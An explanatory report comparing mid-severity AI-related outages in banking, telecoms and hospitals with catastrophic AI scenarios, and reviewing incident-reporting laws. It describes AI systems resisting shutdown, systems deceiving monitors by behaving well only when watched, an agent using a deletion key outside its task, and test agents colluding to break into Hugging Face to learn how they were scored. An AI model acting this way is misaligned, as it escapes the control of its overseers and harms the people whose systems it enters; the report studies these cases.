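Insurers' scenarios usually assume a failure, such as three days without a major cloud provider, and are used to estimate how many customers would claim at once. This gives the size of the loss. To forecast it, the insurer must also estimate how often such a failure would happen, such as once in 200 years. For a new kind of failure, that frequency is largely a matter of judgement. A high estimate helps an insurer sell cover and charge more for it, but also obliges the insurer to set aside more money for claims.

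A rough calculation shows how Gartner could be right even if the risk to any one bank is small. Large British banks have together had about one long outage every five years. If AI directly caused one in ten of these, without changing their total number, Britain would have a long bank outage caused by AI once every 50 years on average. Across 20 countries with similar banks, there would be one every two and a half years on average, which is a yearly chance of about 33%. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the share were one in 100, the 20 countries together would have one such outage every 25 years on average.

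## How do these failures compare with catastrophic scenarios?

These failures are smaller than catastrophic scenarios and easier to recover from. Even if AI shut down a large bank somewhere in the world every few years, the bank would reopen each time, whereas society might never recover from a catastrophe.

| | Mid-severity failure | Catastrophic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None or a few, and often hard to count | Mass deaths, unless the harm is a lasting loss of control |
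| Reversibility | Engineers restore the service, though some people's losses remain | Society may need generations to recover, or may never recover |
| Duration | Hours to weeks | Decades or for ever, even if the event that started it was short |
| Cause | Usually an ordinary fault, sometimes with AI involved | An AI system with a harmful goal, people misusing AI, failures spreading between services, or people gradually handing over too much control |
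| Resistance to correction | Nothing works against the engineers, though repairs may be slow | An AI system may try to prevent its own shutdown, or society may depend on it too heavily to switch it off |

Catastrophic scenarios also differ a good deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the word "existential" for three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a loss of people's influence over their own future. The last could leave people alive and even prosperous. A disaster that killed 50 million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

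### Are the smaller failures really non-deadly?

Some infrastructure failures do kill people. On 18 September 2025, a deadly outage at the Australian telecoms company Optus stopped many callers from reaching Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. According to AAP's *Mistakes gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over about 14 hours, mostly in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. No public evidence links the outage to AI.

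The Optus failure began with an upgrade to a firewall, which filters network traffic. According to an independent review reported by RNZ (2025), Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, but emergency calls did not.

This made the failure unusually hard to notice. Staff who saw early alerts attributed them to the upgrade, and a call centre did not pass on complaints from five people whose emergency calls had failed. Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. If every phone had stopped working, they would probably have known within minutes.

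Optus had a much larger outage in November 2023. It affected about 10 million customers for up to 12 hours, and about 2,700 emergency calls failed, although the first count was 228 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). The 2025 failure was tiny by comparison in customer-hours. That is a poor measure of danger, though, when people rarely use the lost service but may need it to stay alive.

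The number of deaths attributed to the 2025 Optus outage changed as investigators learned more. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the first figure was four, and that police later told Optus that only two deaths were linked to the failure. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm gave the government's figure at the time as three and told senators that Optus had first reported up to ten failed calls.

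A failed call linked to a death may not have caused it, because an ambulance might have arrived too late anyway. Investigators can also miss people who died after they stopped trying to call. Parliament of Australia's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) lists the questions for the Australian Senate's inquiry, including one about "camp-on", which should let a phone use a rival network for emergency calls. The same kind of protection had failed for many Rogers customers in Canada three years earlier.

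Deaths are even harder to count in hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues studied American hospitals during the July 2024 outage. They used a monitoring system they had built to detect ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's records. The system checked whether hospitals' public internet addresses responded every three hours, and whether their patient-record systems answered requests for data every two and a half hours. The researchers compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side.

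Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption that day. Connections to patient records failed 128 times, compared with an average of six times a day beforehand. About 58% of the disruptions detected in the address checks ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days.

The researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 affected services did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including health records, medical scans and monitors for unborn babies. Another 631 either had nothing to do with patient care or were impossible to identify.

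These figures describe services that stopped responding, and the study did not measure deaths or injuries. A hospital's records may have still worked inside the building while the outside connection was down. The checks could not show why a service had stopped, so a few of the disruptions may have had other causes. Most of the sample came from hospitals that use Epic's record software, and the method works less well for services in the cloud or behind firewalls.

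Death records might not settle the question either. Suppose the 759 hospitals normally have 400 deaths a day in total. Through chance alone, the daily total would fall between about 360 and 440 on 19 days out of 20, so 20 deaths caused by the outage would not stand out. Tully and colleagues note that losing clinical systems without warning makes medical errors more likely, which is a good reason to suspect some harm, but nobody knows how much.

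Most bank outages can fairly be called "non-deadly", but the label is doubtful for telephone and hospital outages. The Optus failure still counts as mid-severity because the definition allows for a few deaths.

### What would turn an outage into a catastrophe?

Much more would have to go wrong for one of these failures to become a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki, who look for the barriers that would have to fail before a disaster, write that in critical infrastructure "widespread failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome". Anyone who predicts such an outcome must also explain why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover.

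Suppose an AI agent's mistake cuts off the power in one region. Adapted to this case, their analysis gives five stages:

1. The failure spreads to other regions and services faster than operators can isolate it, and the substitutes fail too.
2. The damage slows the repairs, for example because engineers have no working phones.
3. Governments and companies can no longer coordinate. They may still have fuel, spare parts and skilled staff, but they can't get them to the right places.
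4. Shortages last long enough to kill people in large numbers, as hospitals run out of generator fuel and towns run out of clean water.
5. Something prevents the survivors from ever rebuilding.

The power failure becomes catastrophic at the fourth stage and existential only at the fifth. The stages can overlap, and other kinds of disaster might skip some of them.

Past outages stopped early in this sequence. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers worldwide, but the crashes did not spread from one computer to another, and the technicians repairing them still had power and phones. Rogers's engineers lost phone service, which slowed the repair, but they could borrow SIM cards from rival operators because only Rogers's network had failed.

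A disaster that needs several safeguards to fail is less likely than one that needs a single failure, but the difference shrinks if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose a country has two safeguards against a spreading blackout, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 100. But if half of each safeguard's failures are caused by outages in a phone network they share, both fail about one time in 20.

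Sienicki and Sienicki express the last step as a product:

**chance of an existential outcome through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss**

If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of leading to a permanent loss if it does, the chance of a permanent loss through a catastrophe is 0.2%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper gives no estimates. It adds a separate term for existential outcomes that can happen without a catastrophe, such as a slow loss of human control.

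A large blackout caused by AI would provide evidence about the first factor but almost none about the second. Even a year without power would not show that a country could never restore it.

### Could people switch the AI off?

Engineers can replace a faulty router without resistance, but in the best-known catastrophic scenarios, an advanced AI system tries to stop people from correcting it. As *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains, the usual reasoning is that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system might resist shutdown without any malice. In one thought experiment, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people because they might turn it off.

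Switching off an AI system can fail even when nothing resists. Sienicki and Sienicki describe three obstacles. The activity may be spread across machines that belong to different organisations. Essential services may depend on it, as with the invented bank whose model clears 19,000 suspicious payments a day. People may also notice the problem only after others have acted on the system's output.

Thapa and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a document that a power network operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe change to the network. The operator is short of time and has too many alerts, so he accepts the recommendation, which seems to follow procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information. Switching off the assistant at that point would stop further bad advice, but somebody would still have to find and reverse everything people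 and other programs had done because of it.

Operators can test for these obstacles today. A company that has practised running without its AI system is better prepared for an ordinary outage and for some of the worse scenarios. This practice offers much less protection against a system that hides its behaviour, because staff would not know they needed to switch it off.

### Could many small failures add up to a catastrophe?

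Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on sudden disasters. The "decisive" hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares the second with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

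Her main example is set in 2040. Years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and governments weak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, false stories hamper the emergency response, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a severe but temporary outage.

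Vredenburgh uses this distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI leaves out some ways a threat could develop.

One objection is that societies repair themselves between shocks. Kasirzadeh includes partial recoveries in a diagram of the accumulative path but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall. Whether that happens depends on how quickly damage occurs relative to repair.

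Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, each shock removes 10, and repairs restore one point a month up to the original 100. With one shock a year, the society recovers fully every time. With one every six months, it regains only six of the ten points before the next shock, so it loses four points per cycle and would be close to zero after about 12 years. Only the frequency of the shocks differs between the two cases.

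The objection is a good one for infrastructure. After their outages, RBS and Rogers both made changes that left them better protected against the same failure than before. In the model, this would mean repairs that raise resilience above 100.

This argument is less convincing for trust and skills. Engineers can restore a database in days, but people who stop believing official announcements may take years to trust them again. Skills can also decline without any shock, because staff who let an AI system run a service get less practice at running it themselves.

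Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic supports the objection at least as well as her reply. She accepts that researchers still need to test the accumulative hypothesis with simulations and real data, and nobody has yet measured the strength of the possible mechanism it describes.

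A slower disaster might involve no outages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines existential risks from step-by-step AI development, and connects Kasirzadeh's hypothesis with a 2002 warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity's core values could erode over a long period. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this might happen if people hand over one decision after another because AI makes each one better or faster. Every service could work well throughout, so people tracking outages would see no warning.

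### Do small failures predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how minor accidents relate to major ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People later drew the ratio as a pyramid, with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent rare disasters by reducing common mishaps. If AI failures followed the same pattern, an increase in failures such as deleted databases would be a sign that more serious ones were likely to follow.

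Critics doubt both the ratio and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the figures because Heinrich's original records are unavailable. He also argued that fewer minor accidents do not necessarily mean fewer serious ones. A standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. Preventing falls and cut hands does little to prevent an explosion, because the causes are different.

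Other evidence supports a weaker version of the pyramid. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) studied records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that the chance of a death rose with the number of less serious injuries. Small failures probably help to predict large ones when both have the same causes.

Some causes of AI outages would also contribute to a catastrophe:

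- **Excess permissions.** The agent at PocketOS found a key that could delete a small company's database. An agent that found a similar key at a power company could do far more harm by making the same mistake.
- **Hurried release.** A developer that skips tests to meet a deadline can miss a bug that stops payments, and can equally miss a dangerous ability.
- **Weak shutdown arrangements.** A company that can't run without its AI system will hesitate to stop it, whether the system is rejecting valid payments or doing something much worse.

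These failures have a weaker link to catastrophic scenarios that depend on deception. Customers complain within minutes when payments stop, but a system that behaved well only while people were watching might cause no visible failures until it was too late to correct it.

A good safety record is strong evidence against an ordinary defect but very weak evidence against a tendency to deceive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a serious flaw. If the flaw is an ordinary defect with a 90% chance of causing an outage within a year, a year without an outage lowers the chance that the system is flawed to about 1%. If the flaw is a tendency to deceive that has a 95% chance of staying hidden for the year, a trouble-free year lowers that chance only to about 9.5%.

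Several incidents in 2026 fall between these two cases. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

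The incident at Hugging Face resembled many outages in that weak boundaries let a mistake in one place do damage elsewhere, and the developers could stop their agents once they knew what was happening. But the agents also worked together towards a goal through actions that nobody had authorised, which is a central feature of loss-of-control scenarios. Because the goal was narrow, the incident is poor evidence that the agents were seeking power, though it is much better evidence that a system can cross important boundaries for a trivial reason.

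The incident was also harder to detect than an outage such as a halt in a bank's payments, which the bank would notice in less than a week. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

These incidents make it harder to argue that unauthorised behaviour by AI agents is purely hypothetical. They cannot be used to estimate a ratio of minor failures to catastrophes, as Heinrich did for workplace accidents, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

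### How likely is a catastrophe?

Some sceptics argue that current and near-future AI is seriously dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses, such as believing exaggerated claims about AI or regulating it badly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Argument from Human Frailty. If they are right, serious but non-existential harm is likelier than existential harm. Many people who worry about extinction could accept that ranking, because it could hold whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a million.

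Well-known forecasts are much closer together than that but still differ widely. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues report on a 2022 tournament in which AI experts debated the risks for months with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020).

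| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers in the survey | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
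| Toby Ord | AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century | About 10% |

Researchers disagree more than the medians suggest. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The estimates also describe different events, and all were made before the incidents of 2026.

The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly six. Dividing each group's chance of extinction by its chance of catastrophe gives the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These shares are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

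More experience with mid-severity failures could narrow that gap a little by showing how often AI failures spread and how well people contain them. It would do less to settle the dispute over deceptive systems, because those systems might not cause any outages that could be counted.

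## Which laws already cover AI failures in critical infrastructure?

If an AI agent shut down a large bank for several days, the bank would have to tell its regulators quickly in the EU, Britain or the United States. This duty comes from resilience law, which requires companies to keep essential services running and to report serious interruptions whatever the cause, so the bank would have to file much the same report if a burst pipe had flooded its data centre. AI law regulates AI systems and the companies that develop them. Most of its reporting duties apply only when harm is irreversible or extremely large, so a mid-severity failure usually doesn't trigger them.

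### Rules on keeping services running

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks in their computer systems, test those systems and report major incidents. An incident at a critical service generally counts as major if it passes at least two thresholds, such as two hours of downtime, a tenth of the service's customers affected or €100,000 in costs. The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

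DORA also lets European supervisors examine technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, includes 19 companies, among them AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly an AI model developer.

Operators of power, water, transport and digital infrastructure have similar reporting duties under two EU directives, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) summarises. Under the cybersecurity directive NIS2, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also sets a 24-hour deadline for the first report.

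The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* dates the first stage of the Cyber Resilience Act to 11 September 2026. Since then, software makers have had their own duty to report security problems, such as weaknesses that attackers are already using. A supplier would probably not have to report an ordinary bug under these rules, even if it stopped payments.

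British rules require each bank to identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. A bank might choose two days for outgoing payments. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their limits in severe but plausible scenarios. An AI agent corrupting the live records and the backups together would certainly be severe, but each bank must judge whether it is plausible, and regulators can challenge that judgment.

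Britain also has a regime for critical third parties, which began in January 2025. It gives financial regulators power over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury has designated them. A year after the regime began, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

In the United States, banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that a serious computer incident has happened. According to Venkataraman's *The Interagency 36-Hour Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule Applied to Bank AI Systems*, the incident must materially disrupt, or be reasonably likely to disrupt, service to a material portion of customers, an important line of business or the country's financial stability. The rule also covers incidents without an attacker. When the regulators issued it in 2021,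 their examples included a failed system upgrade that caused widespread outages. Because the 36 hours start when the bank makes its decision, a slow investigation delays the notice, although regulators can object if the bank took unreasonably long.

American telecoms companies must report outages to the Federal Communications Commission based on their size, regardless of cause. The basic threshold is an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 customers for half an hour.

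A broader US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would require operators in many sectors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The requirement starts only when final rules from the cybersecurity agency CISA take effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish them. The law may also not cover many AI accidents, because it concerns events that endanger computer systems "without lawful authority". An AI agent that damages a database while using permissions its owner gave it arguably has that authority.

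### When is infrastructure AI "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples in the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, are a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. Both protect people or equipment, but the water supply and the data centre can run without them.

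Most AI tools that could cause an outage aren't designed as safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to narrow what counts as one. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance don't qualify. That would exclude a coding agent such as Kiro and an agent that tidies a bank's records, regardless of how much damage they could do.

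A component may also fall into the category if its failure could endanger health, safety or property, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. An AI system that balances a power network would be much more likely to qualify on that ground than a bank's record-keeping agent. But the guidelines are a draft, and they also give great weight to the provider's stated purpose.

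The Act's infrastructure category does not include banking. The Act separately treats credit scoring as high-risk, but it exempts AI that detects financial fraud. A fraud-detection model that wrongly blocked a tenth of a country's payments would therefore not count as high-risk under either category.

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in service by those dates will be exempt from most of the rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

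artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report serious incidents, and the Omnibus did not change it. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the Omnibus postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. This seems to mean that the duty is in force but will apply to almost nobody until December 2027.

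### When is a disruption "irreversible"?

The AI Act counts an incident or malfunction as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** The provider has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm.
- **"Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.** The provider has two days.
- **A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.** The deadline is normally 15 days.
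- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The deadline is also 15 days.

The Commission's draft guidance makes "serious" fairly easy to satisfy, since disruption of social and economic activities can be enough. A week without payments would surely qualify. "Irreversible" is much harder to satisfy, and the draft's examples include contaminated water, a power substation that would take years to replace, and financial records that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct.

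The last example matters most to banks. The disruption is reversible if engineers can rebuild every balance from a separate record of payments, even if that takes a month, but irreversible if that record is gone too. Staff may not know on the second day whether the disruption is reversible, so under the draft, providers should send an initial report when they are unsure.

The draft also covers only harm that would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the AI incident. It excludes harm from users' unexpected errors, which would give a supplier an obvious defence if a bank had given its agent far too much access.

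A further rule removes most infrastructure outages from this part of the AI Act. Where DORA, NIS2 or the Critical Entities Resilience Directive already requires an equivalent report, the draft would limit AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. In its example, an AI system rations electricity and repeatedly cuts off low-income areas. The discrimination would be reported to the AI regulator and the blackout to the regulator responsible for electricity.

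The draft isn't fully consistent on this point. Under an earlier paragraph, a disruption that a company has reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. The Commission published the draft for comment in September 2025 and would need to settle which paragraph prevails in a final version.

### What must model developers report?

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty does not depend on the high-risk category. It also applies to developers outside Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

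act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to keep records and report throughout a model's life, including before release. The code repeats the two-day deadline for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

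American states have mainly legislated against larger disasters. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York amended its law in 2026, and it now largely follows California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people in a single incident | The same |
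| Or damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property in a single incident | The same |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Passing a threshold counts only if the model also did at least one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An accidental error that costs $5 billion does not meet the first two conditions, and meets the third only if the model evaded that control.

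SB 53 also requires reports of some smaller incidents. A developer must report a loss of control of a model that injures even one person, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft leads to death or injury. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. None of these requirements would normally apply to an outage that hurt nobody.

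### Does lost business count as property damage?

Lost business fits awkwardly under all these laws. The criteria in the Commission's draft are whether the owner can still use the property, whether anyone can restore it, and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. These work for a burnt-out transformer, but a shop that loses a day's card sales has no damaged object to value. The draft also mentions people's livelihoods and "ripple effects" on related operations, so a regulator could argue for a broader reading. The OECD, whose approach the Commission wants to follow where possible, counts financial losses as harm to property.

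California's law defines property as tangible or intangible, which could include electronic records. It excludes falls in the value of a company's shares and does not mention lost revenue. New York's legislature first passed a version that counted damage to "rights in money or property", which would have covered bank balances more clearly, but the amended law uses California's wording.

Suppose an outage costs a country $1.5 billion: $900 million in lost sales, $400 million in wasted working time and $200 million in unrecoverable payments. Only the $200 million is clearly a loss of property, so the outage probably falls far below California's threshold. If a court also counted the lost sales, the total would be $1.1 billion, which is above the threshold.

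### Three events tested against the laws

The 13-hour Kiro interruption in December 2025, which stopped some AWS customers from seeing their costs, would not have triggered any of these AI laws. It happened in a Chinese region, Kiro was not a safety component, and AWS restored the service. SB 53 took effect about two weeks later and would not have applied anyway, because nobody was hurt.

Resilience law could have covered a similar fault in Europe. EU rules under NIS2 treat a cloud service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes as a significant incident, whether or not AI was involved. A law of this kind would be the most likely to require a report of an AI agent's mistake. However, AWS could argue that a tool for viewing bills is only a small feature of its cloud service.

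Microsoft's one-day global email outage in November 2026 is a better test of the damage thresholds. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause, so AI law did not apply. If an AI agent had made the bad change, the outage might still not have met California's threshold. The estimated loss of $7 billion is seven times that threshold, but most of it was probably lost work rather than lost property.

The agent's conduct would be a second obstacle, because an agent that made an authorised change that turned out badly did not evade anyone's control. The argument that it did would be stronger if it had found a key outside its task and used it without permission, as the agent at PocketOS did. Lawyers could then dispute whether breaking an instruction is the same as evading control, which SB 53 does not settle.

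In the EU, the email outage would not count as irreversible, because the messages eventually arrived. Harm to patients would be more likely to meet the definition. If a hospital missed an urgent referral and the patient became seriously ill, AI would have indirectly caused serious harm to health, which the definition does not require to be irreversible. A model developer might then have to report that one patient's illness but not the day everyone else spent without email. Microsoft, as a cloud provider, would have to report the outage under NIS2 either way.

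In the third event, the invented bank's agent deletes real payments, so staff stop outgoing payments from 10 a.m. on Tuesday until noon on Friday. The disruption is serious but reversible, because the bank has a separate record of the original payments. The agent isn't high-risk either, and in the EU the bank would report under DORA anyway. In California, the deletions would not be theft, because the agent was not trying to take anything and stayed within its permissions.

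Suppose the bank classifies the incident as major when it stops payments. The duties then fall as follows:

| Who | Under resilience law | Under AI law |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | EU: first notice by 2 p.m. on Tuesday. US: by 10 p.m. on Wednesday | No report of the outage |
| The supplier that sold the agent | EU: help the bank, as their contract requires. US: possibly tell the bank as soon as possible | EU: no report, because the agent is not high-risk |
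| The developer of the underlying model | Usually nothing, unless it supplies the bank directly | EU: only if regulators treat the losses as serious harm to property. California: no report |

In the United States, the supplier's duty to report depends on whether it counts as a "bank service provider". If it does, it must warn the bank about an incident that has materially disrupted service for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. Venkataraman, whose company sells AI agents to banks, thinks a reasonable reading of the term includes the developer of a model behind a bank's customer service agent. He also advises banks to write the duty into their contracts, which would be wise even if the law were clearer.

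Under British rules, regulators would not need to settle any of this. If the bank had set a two-day limit for outgoing payments, it would have exceeded that limit by Thursday morning, and the regulators could ask why its recovery plan had failed.

### Where the two bodies of law leave a gap

No law clearly requires a model developer to report that its model caused a costly outage that engineers later repaired. Resilience law requires the operator to report the outage, but the operator may know only that its payments failed. Even if the developer knows that a faulty model update was responsible, AI law clearly requires it to report this only if somebody was seriously hurt or the damage was permanent.

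Splitting reports among regulators matters most in a common-mode failure. If one update makes a model reject valid payments at five banks, financial regulators may receive five reports within a day and notice the connection. If the model also serves a telephone company and a water supplier, the reports go to different regulators, perhaps in different countries, which makes the connection harder to notice. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared laws in ten countries and found little coordination between the rules on telecoms, cybersecurity, data protection and AI. Telecoms rules in particular barely addressed AI, even though networks increasingly rely on it.

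International reporting is also poorly organised. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53, the AI Act and the EU code of practice and found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. They propose eight, which governments could share while keeping their own laws.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the code of practice also sets no obvious deadline for reporting dangerous behaviour that causes no measurable harm. The AI Act's duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be.

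### Are the resilience rules enough?

Some people would say this gap does little harm. A customer who can't pay rent is in the same position whether an agent or a technician deleted the record, and a rule that covers both won't go out of date when the technology changes. Such a rule also avoids the argument about whether AI caused the failure, which went on for months without agreement in the Kiro case. Britain's FCA takes broadly this view and has said it plans no extra rules for AI. The EU partly agrees, since the AI Act defers to other laws that already require an equivalent report.

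This view is largely right about banks. DORA and the British rules already require them to plan for severe failures, and a bank that can restore its records after a faulty software update is well prepared for a faulty AI agent. A second report to an AI regulator would not restore payments any sooner, and it would take time from the staff working on the problem.

This argument is less convincing outside finance, where the rules on suppliers are often weaker, and it depends on operators knowing what is running in their systems. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that infrastructure rules rely on systems having clear boundaries, visible behaviour and identifiable people in charge. When staff use AI tools without approval, an operator can appear to comply while lacking the records to show what happened. For example, if an administrator pasted a chatbot's faulty command into a router, the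 log would show the command but perhaps not where it came from.

Resilience rules also do little to fix faults at their source. They can make a bank stop using a defective model, but they give the bank's regulator no general power to make the developer repair the model or warn other customers. DORA's oversight and Britain's regime for critical third parties could narrow that gap for finance if supervisors added model developers to the lists of companies they oversee. A hospital or water company using the same model would still depend on its contract with the developer, or on the developer's goodwill, to learn about the defect.

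## Do such failures strengthen the case for AI safety regulation?

Costly AI failures strengthen the case for some safety rules, such as limits on what AI agents may do and tests of whether a company can recover from a bad change. They add much less to the case for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, and that case needs other evidence. Even a strong case doesn't guarantee a new rule. Some disasters have led to rule changes within weeks, and others only to hearings and apologies.

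### When does a disaster change policy?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when people notice a problem at the same time as somebody has a solution ready and the political mood favours it. He used the term "focusing event" for a disaster that makes people notice a problem.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later narrowed the term so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports his definition, which requires an event to be sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must fall mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time. The ground stop of November 2026 meets all these conditions, but a gradual rise in small outages from rushed patches does not, even if it costs more in total. Policymakers would notice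 such a rise only through statistics, which hardly anyone collects.

Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which ones will change anything. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution the following year. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side promotes its own explanation. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely leads to change, which usually takes repeated experience of the same problem. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since it may only give more money to existing programmes.

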